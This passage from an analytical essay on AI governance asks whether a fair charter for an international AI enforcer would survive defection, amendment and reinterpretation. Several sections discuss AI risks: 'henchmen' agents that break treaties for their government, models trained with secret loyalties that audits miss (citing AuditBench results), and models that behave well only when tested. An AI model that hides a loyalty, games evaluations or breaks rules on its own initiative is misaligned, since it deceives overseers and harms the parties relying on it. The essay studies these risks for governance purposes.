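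## Whether fair rules would hold once the founders know their positions

A veil of uncertainty affects founders only while they are choosing the rules. One of them may later pull well ahead of the others and find that the fair charter it signed now works against its interests. Most of Weidinger and colleagues' volunteers who chose fairly behind the veil stood by that choice after drawing a rich field, but by then they had no money at stake, whereas a government might be giving up control of most of the world's resources.

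A founder in that position could break the charter openly, get the others to amend it, or keep its wording but change how officials interpret it.

### Open defection

Forethought doubts that sanctions or a damaged reputation would deter a country that could gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking its word. Such a country would be deterred only if it saw a high enough chance that somebody would stop it. How high that chance must be depends on how much the country dislikes risk.

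Suppose an even deal leaves the United States and China with 5,000 units of resources each, and the United States then pulls ahead. If it breaks the deal and succeeds, it gets all 10,000 units. If the enforcer stops it, it is left with 1 unit. On the logarithmic scale from Forethought's model, keeping the deal is worth log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.7, while success is worth 4 and failure 0. If q is the chance that the enforcer stops the United States, breaking the deal is worth 4(1 − q) on average, so keeping it is better once q is above about 7.5%. If the United States valued every unit equally, keeping the deal would be worth 5,000 and breaking it 10,000(1 − q) + q, so q would have to exceed 50% for keeping it to be better.

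An enforcer that would lose twelve fights out of thirteen could deter a very cautious leader, but a leader indifferent to risk would back down only if the enforcer would probably win. The caution that makes a deal worth signing also makes it easier to enforce. But the president who signs the charter may no longer be in power when the chance to seize everything arrives, and her successor may be more willing to take risks.

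The size of the penalty matters too. This table shows how likely the enforcer must be to succeed if failure leaves the leader with more than one unit:

| What the leader keeps if it fails | Logarithmic utility | Square-root utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 7.5% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 units | 15% | 33% | 51% |
| 1,000 units | 30% | 43% | 56% |
| 4,000 units | 76% | 80% | 83% |

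The lower rows are more realistic for a country with nuclear weapons, because the enforcer would hesitate to ruin it. If the worst penalty were losing a fifth of its share, even the cautious leader would break the deal unless the enforcer was more than 75% likely to stop it.

The enforcer also has to notice the breach. If it detects half of all secret breaches and can overcome the leader in half of those cases, it stops only a quarter of all secret breaches. Better monitoring can replace some force, but not all of it. Even with 90% detection, the enforcer would need to win about 56% of confrontations to deter a leader with linear utility who faced ruin.

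The founders cannot measure a future president's appetite for risk, so they would be safest with an enforcer that could probably defeat the strongest country in the world. Whoever captured that enforcer would gain about as much as by winning the AI race. Some proposals try to avoid building such a force. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes schemes in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Finke assumes that no such system will exist, which leaves reputation as the main reason to comply. Reputation, Finke adds, is most valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with the rest.

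Expulsion is unlikely to help. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) reviewed eight studies of international institutions and observed that states rarely lose their membership for breaking the rules. Expelling the leading country from an AI agreement would also free it from the agreement's limits, so the threat would deter it only if the other members could take something away. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) would deny non-members the AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. That threat is much stronger against a country that imports its chips than against one that controls their supply.

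A leader might also be able to leave legally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, lets a member withdraw if it cites extraordinary events. North Korea used this right, but the United Nations does not accept its withdrawal as legitimate. Finke would still allow withdrawal from an AI treaty, with four months' notice, because states are more likely to break an agreement they cannot leave. For a world enforcer, though, that clause would let the leader wait until it was strong enough, withdraw, and then take the 10,000 units without breaking any rule.

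The founders could leave out a withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that doesn't provide for withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for withdrawing, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. Founders who sign because either of them might pull ahead have plainly foreseen that, and they could state this in the charter. The leader would then lose its legal excuse for leaving, but would be just as tempted to leave.

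### Amendment

A leader that does not want a fight might instead buy votes to amend the charter, even if the charter was fair when all the founders signed it. Suppose the leader holds 5,500 units and nine other founders hold 500 each. If seven of the ten can amend the charter, the leader needs six allies. Together they can take all 1,500 units from the remaining three, give each ally 100 and leave the leader with the other 900.

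Requiring unanimity would prevent this, but it would also let any founder block a repair, and the leader may not want one. Better methods get more out of the same computing power, so a fixed cap loosens over time, and a leader who can veto amendments only has to wait. The founders could instead make the cap fall by a set percentage each year unless members voted to hold it. The limit would then stay tight unless the leader won enough votes from other countries to loosen it.

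An enforcer's charter could put a few provisions beyond amendment. The US Constitution barred Congress from ending slave imports before 1808, and Vermeule points out that the article on amendments protected that provision until then. Its purpose was shameful, but the charter could use the same device to protect the rule that no founder may command the enforcer's forces alone. The list should be short, because the more provisions the founders entrench, the more of their mistakes they entrench.

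### Reinterpretation

Reinterpretation is harder to spot than the other two routes. Vermeule observes that later decision-makers may know more than outside observers, who then struggle to tell an honest revision from a self-serving one. For example, a board friendly to the leader could rule that "training" means only the first stage of building a model. The limit would then not cover later stages, which can add a great deal of capability. The board could give a technical reason that few people outside the leading labs could judge.

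The process can even begin on the day of signing. Koremenos and colleagues recount that states joining treaties on prisoners of war may file reservations or statements of how they interpret particular parts. An enforcer's charter could forbid both. It could also include an annex of several hundred imaginary cases with agreed rulings. The founders would agree on the rulings before any of them knew which cases would come up, and a later board would have to explain any ruling that departed from the annex.

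AI agents are another way around the rules. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) warns of "henchmen", agents so loyal to a government that they break its treaties for its benefit without being told to. Other countries could not tell whether the government had asked for the breach. The paper cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. It proposes that states deploy agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty.

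### An enforcer run by AI

Forethought would apply a similar idea to the enforcer itself, by binding the AI systems that command its forces to the treaty. This is meant to prevent capture, a danger that Forethought admits has kept anyone from building a credible enforcer before. A founder can bribe, threaten or replace a human commander, but might not be able to tamper with an AI commander that two rivals had designed together and could both inspect.

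Such a system could make all three routes harder. It would have no officers to win over before a defection, and it could reject any amendment that lacked the required signatures. It might help most against reinterpretation. A human court cannot promise how its successors will rule, but the founders could test the finished system on thousands of imaginary cases before they signed, and then freeze it. They would then choose the system's future rulings, as well as the text, behind the same veil.

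This depends on whether each founder can verify that the other hasn't secretly made the system loyal to themselves. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one where somebody has deliberately made a model advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. The most direct test of detection is *AuditBench* (2026), in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models to each hide one of 14 behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

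With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. Most of the benefit disappeared on models that had learned it from examples and then had the strongest training against confessing. Tools that examined a model's internal workings did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

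If auditors matched the investigator's 58% success rate, a founder who planted a loyalty would have a 42% chance of secretly controlling the enforcer. The real chance could be lower, because the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and today's best models might find more. It could also be higher, because the investigator started with the information that every model had something to hide, which a real auditor would not have, and an enforcer's AI would probably be much better at hiding things than the models in the experiment.

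Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, report that people can already train openly available models to have secret loyalties that audits miss if they examine only the models' answers. They are still hopeful, because a secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular, which gives investigators something to look for. An enforcer's auditors would have only a few possible beneficiaries to check. They could give the system descriptions of violations that differ only in the country's name. If it ordered a shutdown in 90% of Chinese cases and 80% of American ones, about 200 cases for each country would usually be enough to reveal the difference.

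A disloyal system might behave well only during the test. Some models can already tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, still listed how to check whether a system works as specified among the topics for research. *AI Integrity* (2026) urges the US government to start new programmes on detecting subverted models. On this evidence, neither country could yet verify an AI commander well enough to trust it with a force stronger than its own army.

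Even a loyal system might fail to follow the treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a milder arrangement, in which a leading country writes respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that specifies how its AI should behave. It concedes that training sometimes fails to produce the specified behaviour. *Mind The Gap* (2026) raises the related objection that the proposal for treaty-following agents assumes an AI can reflect on a legal question and refuse an illegal order.

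Even with better verification, the founders would have to decide who may change the system. If nobody can, it will keep enforcing any mistakes they built in, but if somebody can, a founder will try to capture the update process instead of the commander. An off switch has the same problem, since a leading country that could turn the enforcer off alone would do so just before defecting. The founders could give keys to five countries and require three of them to agree to a shutdown. The leading country would then need two accomplices, and any three of the others could still shut down a system that had gone wrong.

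### General and prospective decisions

Whoever runs the enforcer will keep making new decisions after everyone knows who is ahead. Much of Vermeule's article is about how a constitution can keep officials uncertain in that situation. For example, it can require decisions to apply only to future conduct, or require them to be general.

Vermeule uses three imaginary laws to show why rules must apply both to future acts and to people in general. The first imposes the death penalty on anybody who steals from now on, the second on anybody who has already stolen, and the third on anybody named Vermeule who steals from now on. A legislator can safely vote for the second if she knows that she and her friends have never stolen, and the third threatens only people named Vermeule. Only the first could one day be used against the legislators who passed it. The US Constitution forbids ex post facto laws,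 which punish people retroactively, and bills of attainder, in which a legislature punishes particular people without a trial.

Officials can get around a ban on naming people by describing them instead. Suppose three labs are planning training runs that need 10, 4 and 3 units of computing power, and a board friendly to the two smaller labs caps all future runs at 8 units. The board hasn't named anyone, but for now its cap stops only the largest lab.

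American lawyers have two tests for laws of this kind, and neither works well here. Under the closed-class test, a law is suspect if it burdens a group that nobody can later enter or leave. A penalty for "any lab that had trained a model above 8 units by last March" would fail, but the cap would pass, because smaller labs could grow large enough for it to apply to them. Under the other test, a law is suspect if its purpose is to punish, so judges would have to guess at the board's motives. They may also be too lenient. The Supreme Court once upheld a law that applied only to Richard Nixon's papers on the ground that he was a "legitimate class of one", a decision Vermeule calls dubious. A board could easily say the same of the world's most advanced lab.

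Advance notice and a minimum term offer better protection. If every lab doubles the size of its runs each year, the second lab will reach the cap in one year and the third in about 17 months. If the charter makes the board announce any cap two years ahead and keep it for five years, the smaller labs will support a cap only if they are willing to live under it themselves. But if the board could impose a cap tomorrow and lift it in six months, the smaller labs could use it to hold back the leader without being limited themselves. Notice does not help when a rule depends on something lasting, such as how a lab's models split words into tokens. For those rules, the charter could require the board to publish each draft's effect on every lab's current models, which would at least make a targeted rule obvious.

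The American bans on retroactive and targeted laws cover burdens but not favours, although some state constitutions also restrict special benefits. An enforcer's charter would have to cover both, because permission to exceed a cap could be worth as much to a lab as a ban on its rival.

Two years' notice would be far too long if a lab discovered a dangerous method that no rule yet covered. The charter could let the enforcer halt a run at once but punish a lab only for breaking rules already in force. American law similarly allows many retroactive civil regulations but no retroactive criminal penalties. Vermeule suggests this is because criminal penalties do cruder and more serious harm, while legislatures need flexibility elsewhere.

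A halt could still decide a race. If American labs lead by seven months, stopping only them for two months would erase more than a quarter of their lead. An emergency halt should therefore apply to every run that uses the same method, in any country, and expire unless a separate body renews it.

### Dividing power among rivals

James Madison doubted that people could be made impartial. In *Federalist* No. 10 he called it impracticable to give all citizens the same interests, and in No. 51 he proposed setting "opposite and rival interests" against one another. Vermeule explains that veil rules try to change an official's motives, while the separation of powers leaves officials as selfish as before and limits what any one of them can do.

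An enforcer on Madison's plan might have one body to write the limits, a second to inspect (with inspectors still chosen by lot), a third to judge disputes and a fourth to command its forces. Dividing power this way does more to protect countries from abuse by the enforcer than to ensure that the enforcer acts when it should. If a founder had an independent 30% chance of capturing each body, it would have less than a 1% chance of capturing all four but a 76% chance of capturing at least one, which might be enough to block action against that founder.

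Recusal would reduce the risk of deadlock if each founder's appointees stood aside when their own country was under investigation. Similarly, the chief justice presides over the Senate's impeachment trial of a US president in place of the vice president, because the vice president would succeed a convicted president. With only two great powers, recusal would leave the accused country's main rival in charge, so appointees from other countries would have to hold the deciding votes.

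The calculation also assumes that the four bodies fail independently, which might not be true if AI ran them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives central banks as an example of how separate checks normally work. A bank's reasoning may be obscure, but its officials must still answer to legislators, and politicians can replace them. If a superintelligent system held power, every check would depend on whether people could judge its work, so the checks would tend to fail together. Rost mentions using several AI systems with different goals as a possible remedy. The systems would have to come from different developers, because four copies of one model would share any secret loyalty.

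Madison's method still needs a fair founding, because somebody has to create the separate bodies and decide who appoints them. In *A Square Peg in a Round Hole*, Georg Vanberg follows Buchanan in arguing that people choose independent courts and supermajority rules at the constitutional stage because they expect to lose some later votes. A founder that was sure of winning would have less reason to accept them, and if it was strong enough to appoint the heads of all four bodies, keeping the bodies separate would not limit its power.

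Distrust can partly replace uncertainty, though. Even if the United States and China were sure of their futures, each could refuse the other sole control of the inspectors, the judges and the army if it distrusted the other and was strong enough to walk away. Madison's method therefore needs a founding that is fair in at least one respect: no founder controls enough of these bodies to act alone. Other countries would also need appointments of their own in the original charter, or the two rivals could still agree to exempt themselves.
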